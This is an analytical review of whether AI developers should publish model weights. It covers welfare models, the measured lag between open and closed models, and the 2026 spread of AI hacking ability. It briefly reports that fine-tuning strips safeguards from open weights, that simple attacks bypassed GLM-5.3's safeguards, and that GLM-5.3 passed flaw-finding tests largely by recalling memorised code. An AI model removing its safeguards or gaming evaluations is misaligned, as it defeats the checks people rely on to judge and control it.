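Developers apply similar reasoning when they assess marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that from existing models and other technologies. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it compared them with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI put more emphasis on this comparison than in earlier releases because it could do little about a model once the weights were public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it only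 replicates cheap and accessible capabilities, but notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the more serious objection that a series of releases can greatly increase risk even if each one looks acceptable. If ten successive releases each raise the total risk by 5%, the total rises by 63%, yet every developer can truthfully say that its own model changed little. In Commey's terms, each release raises the acquisition rates that the next developer will cite as a reason to publish. The welfare model takes those rates as given, so it doesn't count this effect among the harms of a release.

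### The four policies at baseline values

The full model replaces linear harm with a curve, on which a large adversary lead over defenders does disproportionately more harm than a small one. Commey reports the total welfare of each policy, and readers can calculate its components from the paper's formulas and inputs. The units are arbitrary, and only the differences between policies matter.

| Policy | Broad benefits | Harm from sophisticated adversaries | Opportunistic misuse | Irreversible loss and cost of delay | Welfare |
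|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window, 1.72 years | 0.75 | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.38 | −1.067 |
| Open weights with safeguards | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.38 | −1.112 |
| Controlled access | 0.23 | 1.62 | 0.07 | 0 | −1.459 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 1.14 | 0.81 | 1.77 | 0.52 | −1.955 |

The defender-first window ranks first by a narrow margin, mainly because it delays opportunistic misuse. The resulting reduction in harm is slightly larger than the loss from delaying the benefits. The defenders' head start contributes little, because the window reaches fewer defenders than open weights would. Harm from sophisticated adversaries is therefore about the same as under immediate safeguarded release.

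This also explains why the best window is as long as 1.72 years. The chance that defenders finish first hardly rises after the first year, but each further month still holds off the opportunistic attackers. Commey capped the window at two years and warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is so close to the cap.

With all other inputs at their baseline values, control beats immediate safeguarded release only if the adversary's acquisition rate, λ_S, is below about 0.34, which corresponds to a mean wait of three years. To beat a two-year defender-first window as well, control needs a λ_S below about 0.15, a mean wait of almost seven years. A developer that accepted Commey's other numbers would therefore have to think its rivals were very slow before keeping a model under control indefinitely.

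But those other numbers can reverse a ranking that appears to depend on security. Commey assumes that the broad benefits of privacy, competition and local control are worth 0.34 a year under safeguarded release and 0.08 under control. If they were worth 0.08 under every policy, control would be the best of the four at the baseline, without any change in acquisition rates.

Commey also varies opportunistic misuse and the adversaries' speed together, and each of the four policies is best under some combination. When misuse is very low, minimally restricted weights are best, because safeguards have little to deter. Safeguarded release is best at moderate levels of misuse, and this range is wider when adversaries are faster. The defender-first window is best at higher levels, and control is best when misuse is severe and adversaries are slow.

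When adversaries are more than about 2.2 times as fast as defenders, the best window for some parameter values is either a few days or almost two years. Both beat immediate release by less than 0.01, so the choice barely matters, even though an optimiser will return a precise window length.

### 2,048 alternative sets of inputs

Commey tests how much the ranking depends on the baseline by recalculating it for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly over chosen ranges. Safeguarded open weights rank first in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, control in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

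These shares measure the fraction of the chosen input space where each policy ranks first. The 43.6% share for safeguarded release would be the probability that it is the right policy only if every combination of inputs were equally likely, and nobody has evidence for that.

The share of parameter points at which each policy wins changes considerably with the width of the ranges sampled. Commey tests narrower and wider ranges around the same baseline. For example, the ratio of λ_S to λ_D runs from 0.6 to 2.2 in the narrow version and from 0.15 to 4 in the wide one. Control wins at 7.7% of the narrow points and 32.3% of the wide ones, where it almost ties with safeguarded release at 33.4%. An advocate of either policy could increase its share by choosing different ranges, without any new fact about AI.

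The comparison between inputs is more informative. Commey divides the range of each input into quarters and counts how often each policy wins in each quarter. These are the shares for controlled access:

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries' speed relative to defenders' | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| One-time loss under controlled access | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Extra broad benefits of the other policies | 31.5% | 6.5% |
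| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |

The one-time loss under control represents failures such as a break-in at the provider, political capture or an outage that hits everyone who depends on the service at once. This loss affects control's share about as much as the adversaries' speed does. The broad benefits affect the share twice as much, and misuse affects it nearly three times as much. These effects also depend on the chosen ranges, but they don't support the idea that rivals' speed is the main consideration in a release decision.

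Commey scales the extra benefits of all the other policies up or down together, so open weights always bring a larger extra benefit than a defender-first window does. The discount rate, the curvature of harm and the number of defenders each policy reaches also stay fixed.

In a separate test, Commey adds delays of up to nine months before each group can use a published model. Immediate safeguarded release then beats the defender-first window only if defenders can start using the model sooner than sophisticated adversaries, which is unlikely for a model that needs dozens of specialised chips.

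### The case for restriction and the case for release

The case for restriction is mostly about opportunistic misuse and irreversibility. A developer that hosts a model can watch for suspicious use, limit or cancel accounts, update the safeguards and shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses all of these powers over any copy that someone downloads. Other people can then remove the safeguards, connect the model to tools and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to remove safeguards.

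Publishing a dangerous model is also harder to correct than withholding a harmless one, because a developer can publish a withheld model later but can't take back a published one. Commey's I is meant to capture this irreversibility as an expected loss, but it doesn't include the value of waiting for better evidence. If a few more months of testing could show whether a model is dangerous, the welfare model understates the case for a temporary delay.

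The first argument for release is that it helps people who can't build such models themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that open weights let them adapt a model to a minority language or to medical notes, run it without sending sensitive data to another company, and look for flaws that its developer missed. Gomes reports that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that advanced AI needs. Without open weights, most of the rest would depend on a foreign provider. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, cited in *Media Monitor* (2026), thinks preventing a mass concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models.

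Few participants defend either extreme. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is among the more cautious people in the debate, but in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) he opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main worry is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the US, a risk that does not depend on whether anyone publishes weights.

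The two sides can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it. If Anthropic is right, publishing a capable model can do harm. But opportunistic attackers now have GLM-5.3 regardless of what American developers do, so withholding a model of similar ability protects less than it did.

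Neither side can put reliable numbers on its argument. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the extra risk from open-weight models, compared with closed ones, as still unclear. The broad benefits are no better measured, although they influence Commey's results more than the adversaries' speed does.

### Models in which the players respond

In Commey's model, adversaries and defenders acquire substitutes at fixed rates and don't react to each other. Two other models from 2026 treat release as a game between players who do react, but neither contains a random acquisition time.

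In the model by Landolt and colleagues, the developer chooses how long defenders have a new AI model to themselves, and the adversary gets it on the day that period ends. The adversary cannot get it any other way, and there is no competing lab that might publish a similar one. The acquisition time is therefore a policy choice. The only randomness comes afterwards, in the weekly attempts to exploit or patch flaws.

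In this game, the adversary's hacking responds to policy. The adversary chooses how to build its exploits, and the defender takes this into account when deciding what to ship. Giving defenders a head start is the developer's best choice in 80 to 95% of random draws, depending on which generation of models it is releasing. The draws vary the models' estimated abilities but never let the adversary get the new model early, so they don't test how the result holds up under the uncertainty that λ_S represents.

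The two models also give different results when both sides get the same capability. Landolt and colleagues find that it hardly helps defenders. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare rises only from −13.79 to −13.22, because a patch takes more steps than an exploit. Giving the defender a head start raises its welfare to −9.47. At Commey's baseline, by contrast, giving everyone the model reduces the harm caused by sophisticated adversaries from 1.62 to 1.03.

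The difference comes from the value Commey places on wider participation. If extra participants contributed nothing, this harm would be 1.76 under safeguarded release and 1.71 under control, so release would no longer reduce it. Landolt and colleagues model a single defender and leave this effect out. The choice between the two models therefore depends partly on whether thousands of additional maintainers would find and fix flaws that a few large companies miss, which Commey lists among the quantities nobody has measured.

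Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, ask why developers publish their models. Each team in their race has a progress score and cares only about its distance from the best competitor. Opening a model raises the team's own score, through outside contributions and easier recruitment, but also raises its rivals' scores. A team therefore opens its model if doing so raises its own score more than its best competitor's.

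Suppose the leader has a score of 100 and a second team has 60. If the second team opens its model, it might gain 4 points and the leader 1, so the gap shrinks from 40 to 37. If the leader opens its model, it might also gain 4 points, but the second team could learn enough to gain 10, which shrinks the gap to 34. Because opening either model narrows the gap, the leader keeps its model closed and the second team opens its own.

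This model explains one of the channels in Commey's λ, competitors' releases, but it doesn't include time, so it can't predict how long a rival will wait. These releases are partly a choice, and a team that has fallen behind has a reason to publish even when the leader withholds. Subsidies or legal exemptions for open models strengthen that reason, and would raise the acquisition rates of everyone who can use what the team publishes.

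The model by Mladenovic and colleagues is less useful for judging whether publication is desirable, because it defines social welfare as the sum of all scores, with no term for misuse. If every release adds to somebody's progress and reduces nobody's, that sum is highest when everyone publishes everything.

A developer's interests can lead it to release too little or too much. Commey notes that control protects subscription revenue whether or not it improves security, so a company may withhold more than is good for society. It may also publish too much, for instance to undercut a competitor's product, if other people bear the harm from misuse. In the model of Landolt and colleagues, the developer bears the losses from delay and may therefore choose a head start that is too short.

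All three models leave out the possibility that restriction makes adversaries try harder. Gomes argues, without a formal model, that restrictions push demand towards smuggling, informal use and foreign providers unless there is a supervised alternative. Gomes's examples include a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, in breach of US export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

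Both examples concern evasion of other rules, and neither shows how much faster a state would obtain a particular withheld model. The effect could still matter, because if restriction raised λ_S from 0.95 to 1.5, the welfare of controlled access at Commey's baseline would fall from −1.46 to −1.59. Gomes proposes publishing weights widely and building the supervision into the chips that run them, but concedes that older chips without such controls would stay in use for years.

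## How long open-weight models have taken to match closed ones

The acquisition rates in Commey's model are assumptions. The closest thing to a measured waiting time in AI is the release-date lag. This is the time between the release of a closed model, which customers can use only through its developer, and the release of an open-weight model that scores about the same. Recent estimates range from about two months to ten, mainly because analysts use different tests and count from different dates. Almost all of them are for models that were already on sale, so they provide little direct evidence about a model that stays secret.

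### The copies of GPT-2 and GPT-3

The nearest precedent for withholding a model is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI was worried about misuse, so it published a paper and a small version but held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. Six months later, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Other groups may have replicated it too, since OpenAI said these conversations involved proprietary systems and it was unclear whom to approach.

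Two students at Brown University then trained their own copy of the full GPT-2 model and put the weights online (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, *OpenGPT-2*). They used free cloud computing worth an estimated $50,000, according to Sagar's *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*. OpenAI released the full model on November 5, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI acknowledged that other developers had released larger models by then. Withholding the model for nine months therefore delayed the general public's access to such a model by less than nine months, and that of several capable groups by about six months at most.

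GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, was much more expensive to copy. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's report for Rethink Priorities, traced its spread. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Meta took 23 months to produce OPT-175B, the first successful replication of GPT-3 and the first equally good model with downloadable weights. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded when Cottier wrote in late 2022, so its replication time is a censored observation.

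For most rivals, the main obstacle was a lack of computing power, followed by a lack of expertise. DeepMind and Google had both, and Cottier thinks they lacked only the insight that models like GPT-3 were worth building, which OpenAI's papers supplied. Cottier estimates that without those papers, it would have taken about six months for anyone else to discover such a model or the scaling laws behind it, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

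Meta's release of OPT-175B was also a common shock, a single event that gave many actors access at once. Cottier found no university, small company or state lab that had trained a comparable model by itself in those two years. After the release, hundreds to thousands of researchers could get the weights on request.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI, a research institute, measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. In October 2025 it measured, for each score, the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it. The lag averaged 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI's headline figure was three months.

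Individual gaps varied a lot. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4. It scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, which Epoch AI treats as a tie because the difference is not statistically significant. In mid-2024, Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, and closed models did not lead again until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

For January to May 2026, Epoch AI used a different procedure. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap for that day was the time between the two dates. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted the closed model as significantly better if the open model beat it in fewer than 5% of the resamples.

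The average gap was four months. The matching rule favors open models, since a closed model can score higher in 94% of the resamples and still count as matched. If the open model must score higher to count as a match, the average rises to six months. Because the procedure changed, the increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, contained no newer estimate for general capability as of late November 2026. It did include lags of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly and six to seven months in hacking ability.

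Other analysts have estimated quite different lags for the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was level with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, used its own evaluations and found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

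Part of the difference may come from benchmarks whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The post suggests that developers of open models fail to filter test questions out of their training data, tune their models to the tests, or both, and that the gap is probably even larger on real work. But it also notes that the private figure could be too high, because evaluators often run open models through outside hosts, which sometimes serve them badly, and because OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one private benchmark.

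The analyses also disagree about the trend. On yaroslavvb's index, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. In Doubleword's company blog post *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, the average lag over 18 benchmarks is flat at just under five months, but the lag fell from 15 months to one or two in coding and rose moderately in most other areas. The analyses therefore support different answers about whether the hazard rate has risen since 2024.

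### Five lags in days

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found the best open-weight model well short of the frontier on the date in Doubleword's title, scoring 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate of general capability based on item response theory, a method from educational testing.

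The calculation is simple. Raschka takes the day on which a model's weights became public and looks back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had at least the same score. These are the lags for five flagship releases:

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 23, 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
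| Kimi K3 | July 27, 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 4, 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 1, 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

Raschka names the closed model for the last two. The other three are inferred by counting back from the publication date, which in each case gives the release date of the model shown.

The five lags have a mean of 107 days and a standard deviation of 46 days, so the standard deviation is 0.43 times the mean. For exponential waits, this ratio should be near 1. With five values, chance could still explain the difference, but five independent exponential waits would vary this little relative to their mean only about 5% of the time. An Erlang distribution with five or six steps would give about the observed ratio.

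The larger set from yaroslavvb is harder to reconcile with a constant hazard. It contains 23 releases, each of which beat every earlier open-weight model, with lags of 2.2 to 9.8 months. Under a constant hazard, lags follow an exponential distribution, whose density is highest at zero, so some of the 23 should be very short. If the true mean were 9.8 months, the longest lag in the set, the chance that all 23 lags would exceed 2.2 months would be 0.6%. With a more plausible mean of five months, it would be about 1 in 25,000.

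### Counting backward and counting forward

These calculations treat the lags as independent waiting times, which they aren't. A developer considering withholding a model wants to know how long the world would go without an equivalent. This is the forward lag, the time from the closed model's appearance until the first open-weight model matches it. Raschka and yaroslavvb calculate backward lags, starting from an open-weight model and looking for the closed model that first reached the same level.

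Forward and backward lags can differ widely in the same data. Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026. Of Raschka's five open-weight models, the first to outscore it was Kimi K3.1 Pro, on November 4. The forward lag for Fable 5 is 148 days, unless another open-weight model outscored it sooner. The backward lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro is only 64 days, because it also matched the newer Fable 5.1. Ergo's 175-day lag doesn't measure how long anyone waited for a model like Fable 5, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available. Without Ergo, the ratio of standard deviation to mean falls to 0.33.

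*How far behind are open models?* comes closer to measuring the forward lag by setting many thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, it records the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model doing so. On one benchmark, Kimi K2.5 was the first open model to cross a threshold that a closed model had crossed about ten months earlier, although Kimi K2.5 itself was less than ten months behind.

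The post still sensibly dates each gap by the open release, because sorting by the closed release would limit the recent gaps to those that open models had already closed, which are the short ones. Closed models that no open model has matched, such as Claude Fable 5.2, are censored observations, and an average that leaves them out does not indicate how long they will stay unmatched.

Selection also makes the lags look more alike than they are. An open-weight model that arrived 18 months late would attract little attention and probably not appear in a table of flagship releases. If the true waits were exponentially distributed but the table included only those under six months, the ratio of their standard deviation to their mean could fall from 1 to as low as 0.58.

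The lags also depend on one another. Moonshot made two of Raschka's five models and presumably built the second on what it learned from the first. Open-weight developers can also study each other's published models. Every backward lag is measured back to the release date of a closed model, so all the values depend on when a few American companies launched their products. If closed and open developers both release major models every few months, the lags will be fairly regular even if the underlying research progresses irregularly.

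So the low ratio is good evidence that the published lags are not exponentially distributed, but much weaker evidence about any particular rival's hazard rate.

### From a release date to an actor's acquisition time

Every closed model in Raschka's table was on sale while open-weight developers were catching up. Rivals could query it, distil it and read what its developer had published about it, and they knew that a model this good was possible. A rival trying to match a model that exists only inside a company has none of these advantages unless information leaks. Release-date lags should therefore be shorter than the time taken to match a secret model, though nobody knows by how much. Cottier's estimate of six months for GPT-3 covers only the time to make the discovery.

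The start and end dates are also wrong for some rivals. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI warns that leading closed labs do not always release their best models. If the closed developer had its model three months before release, a lag of 107 days becomes about 200. But open-weight developers also have their models before they publish them. DeepMind had Gopher seven months after GPT-3 appeared, and Cottier estimates that it then delayed publishing the results for nine months. Publication dates therefore made DeepMind look much slower than it was.

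For a state, the relevant date may be when any of its labs has the capability, even if the lab doesn't publish the weights. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This average is longer than Epoch's estimates of the lag for open-weight models in general, partly because some of the best open-weight models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, were American.

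An actor that depends on public weights also has to get the model running. Few people own the dozens of chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, but many can rent them or pay a hosting company that already runs the model. Skill may take longer to acquire than chips. For BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022, Cottier estimated that a top computer science graduate would need about three months of effort to run it independently. Adding three months to Raschka's mean lag would nearly double the wait. BLOOM could produce 150 million words a day for about $240 once it was running.

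Whether the result is an adequate substitute depends on the task. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own tests. Fable 5 had been out for five weeks when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so a rival that cared about one of those 12 tasks hardly had to wait, but it may have had to wait until November or longer for one of the others.

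Release-date lags also leave out theft and leaks, which can be much faster than development. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers on request, and someone put them online a week later (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024).

It would therefore be a mistake to convert the mean lag of 107 days into a hazard rate of 3.4 a year and use it as λ_S in Commey's model, in place of 0.95. The lags are more useful for estimating λ_O, the rate for opportunistic attackers, who mostly have to wait for someone to publish a model.

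### Falling costs and the adaptation buffer

The lag between the closed and open frontiers can stay the same for years because both are moving, but a dangerous capability, such as enabling a novice to attack a power grid, is a fixed level of performance. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that this makes such a capability very hard to contain. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, but once someone has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly.

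The example that covers the longest period is GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison 2026). In January 2026, Karpathy could train a model with a higher score for about $73, so the cost had fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Cottier estimates that the final training run for GPT-3 cost $12 million and that the equivalent run for OPT-175B two years later cost $1.7 million, a fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

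If the cost of building a capability falls by a factor of 2.5 a year, an actor with a tenth of the budget can afford it about two and a half years later. If the capability costs $100 million at first, an actor with $10 million can afford it after about two and a half years and an actor with $1 million after about five. For each actor, the hazard of independent development is close to zero until about that time and rises afterwards.

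A smoother version makes the hazard rise in proportion as the cost falls. If an actor's hazard starts at 0.1 a year and stays constant, the actor has a 10% chance of success in the first year and a 26% chance within three. If the hazard grows by a factor of 2.5 every year, the chances are 15% and 80%. The two models are hard to tell apart at first, so an early record that fits a constant hazard is only weak evidence that the hazard isn't growing.

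Toner concludes that governments can't keep a dangerous AI capability from spreading indefinitely, because they would have to monitor more and more people who need less and less equipment. Bernardi and colleagues make the same argument, but add that rules for the most advanced models may remain workable for longer because few actors can build them. Toner also supports some controls on frontier AI, such as limits on chip exports.

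For capabilities that will spread, Toner proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it is widely available. During that time, operators of power grids and hospitals could improve their security, and health agencies could stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines. Better forecasting lengthens the buffer by starting it earlier, and temporary restrictions do so by postponing its end. Toner therefore favours delaying open releases and objects only to making permanent control the goal.

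The buffer is easier to plan around if waits vary little in length. Under an exponential distribution with a mean of one year, the buffer has an 8% chance of lasting less than a month. Under an Erlang distribution with five steps and the same mean, that chance is about 0.01%. Neither distribution accounts for leaks like the one from Meta, which can end the buffer at any time.

Those who favour stricter limits include Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose proposal Toner is answering. They would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into models. Their case is strongest for attacks that could kill millions, because even one success would be unacceptable and society may not be able to prepare within a year or two. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make already public models much more dangerous.

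Supporters of limits can also point out that the fall in costs depends partly on what developers share. Cottier describes a "diffusion cascade", in which published datasets, software and training methods help others build the model itself. Cottier thinks that delays in publishing the GPT-3 and Gopher papers probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, but gives no precise estimate. If restrictions meant that costs fell by a factor of 1.5 a year rather than 2.5, the actor with $1 million in the example above would need more than eleven years instead of five.

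Secrecy alone probably could not achieve this. Much of the saving between GPT-3 and OPT-175B came from better chips, which can be up to six times as efficient as the older ones. That is a reason to control chips too, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose, but a rival needs fewer chips as costs fall. Developers who are behind would also have to keep their work secret, and in the race that Mladenovic and colleagues describe, they have the most reason to publish.

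## Forecasts and outcomes for advanced AI hacking ability in 2026

Release-date lags mostly describe models that rivals could already buy access to. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is closer to a withheld capability. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post on Anthropic's website, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call it the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (code that uses a software flaw to attack a system) by itself from start to finish. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

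The secrecy was only partial after June 9, when Anthropic introduced a modestly stronger successor, Mythos 5. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 restricted to vetted organisations but put Claude Fable 5 on general sale the same day. Baptista and Chen describe Mythos as Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, so rivals could then study or distil most of the model's general skills, though probably not its hacking ability.

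### What forecasters expected

Anthropic made the first forecast on the day of the announcement, writing that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Lambert (2026) later quoted this line in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* as an example of exaggerated alarm. The forecast gives no timeframe, so it is almost impossible to score. Leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, were only slightly more specific on June 22, when they warned that AI models would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

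Also in June, Anthropic's deputy security chief said open-weight models were about 7 to 10 months away, which would mean January to April 2027.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI did not make a forecast from this trend, but a forecaster who extended it would have expected closed models in general to reach Mythos Preview's level in early November. Open-weight models, which usually come several months later, would have followed in the spring of 2027.

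In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In this attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

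AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It warned that this estimate didn't predict whether they would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Adding 4 to 7 months to April 7 despite this warning would have put the expected match between August 7 and November 7.

### A closed competitor in 23 days

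Another closed developer, OpenAI, may have matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability before the end of April. AISI reported on April 30 that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. No model before these two had completed it. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

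OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in 23 days, so its development must have been well advanced before Anthropic announced anything. April 7 is the right starting date for measuring how long Anthropic alone had the capability, but it is almost no help in estimating how long OpenAI needed to develop it.

The match was also less complete than it looked, partly because some of the first comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview. In mid-May, AISI reported that a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). According to Epoch AI, Project Glasswing participants received this stronger version in April. The stronger version was much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits, but several benchmarks in use that spring were too easy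 to show the difference.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its US counterpart, reports that four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones by July 23. The best did so in six or seven runs out of ten. The study does not name the four models, and some may be Anthropic's own. So a closed competitor could have matched the early version within a month and the stronger one on this test within three and a half months.

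But ten runs is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 50% would complete three or fewer runs 17% of the time, so models with quite different abilities could score 2 or 3 out of 10.

### Open-weight models at finding flaws

Open-weight models may have had almost no lag behind Mythos Preview in finding software flaws. Epoch AI found it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at this task, because Project Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search. A startup called AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's ability. Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, of low severity, in curl, which is heavily audited software whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners.

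In June, two security firms found GLM-5.2 on par with leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Its successor, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test based on known flaws, while Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

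This tie is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have nearly reached the highest possible score on CyberGym, which would leave a better model little room to stand out. Models can also find flaws with the help of code they remember from training. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, and such memory contributed to about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it examined (Pogorelec 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it doesn't necessarily favour GLM-5.3, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how well open or closed models would do on unfamiliar code.

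### Open-weight models at exploiting flaws

Exploiting flaws took open-weight models longer. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model is given a description of each flaw, and its score reflects how far it gets towards full control. Kimi K3 scored 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) puts the average for the top US models at 76%. Kimi K3 never achieved full control, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

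The Decoder suggests that this is because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a rival that trains on Claude's answers would see few examples of that skill. AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' safeguards for their tests, so the results showed abilities that ordinary customers could hardly reach. If this explanation is right, the distillation channel has a lower rate for exploits than for general coding, even when the rival and the model are the same.

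Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but withheld the weights until August 28 (Cornelißen 2026, *GLM-5.3*) to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. By Z.ai's figures, the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a six-hour test on a larger set of flaws, it completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Developers' own scores deserve some suspicion, but Z.ai's figure of 24.4% for the older GLM-5.2 agrees with the official result.

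Anthropic then ran its own comparison of GLM-5.3 with the original Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Chance could easily explain the difference. Fasano and colleagues wrote on September 29 that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". They also reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests.

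Anthropic had an interest in warning about open-weight models, but the finding also meant its own head start was over. The ExploitBench scores do not directly contradict the finding, because Mythos 5 is modestly stronger than Mythos Preview and the tests differ. Together, the finding and the scores suggest that GLM-5.3 was an adequate substitute for some exploit work but clearly worse at other work.

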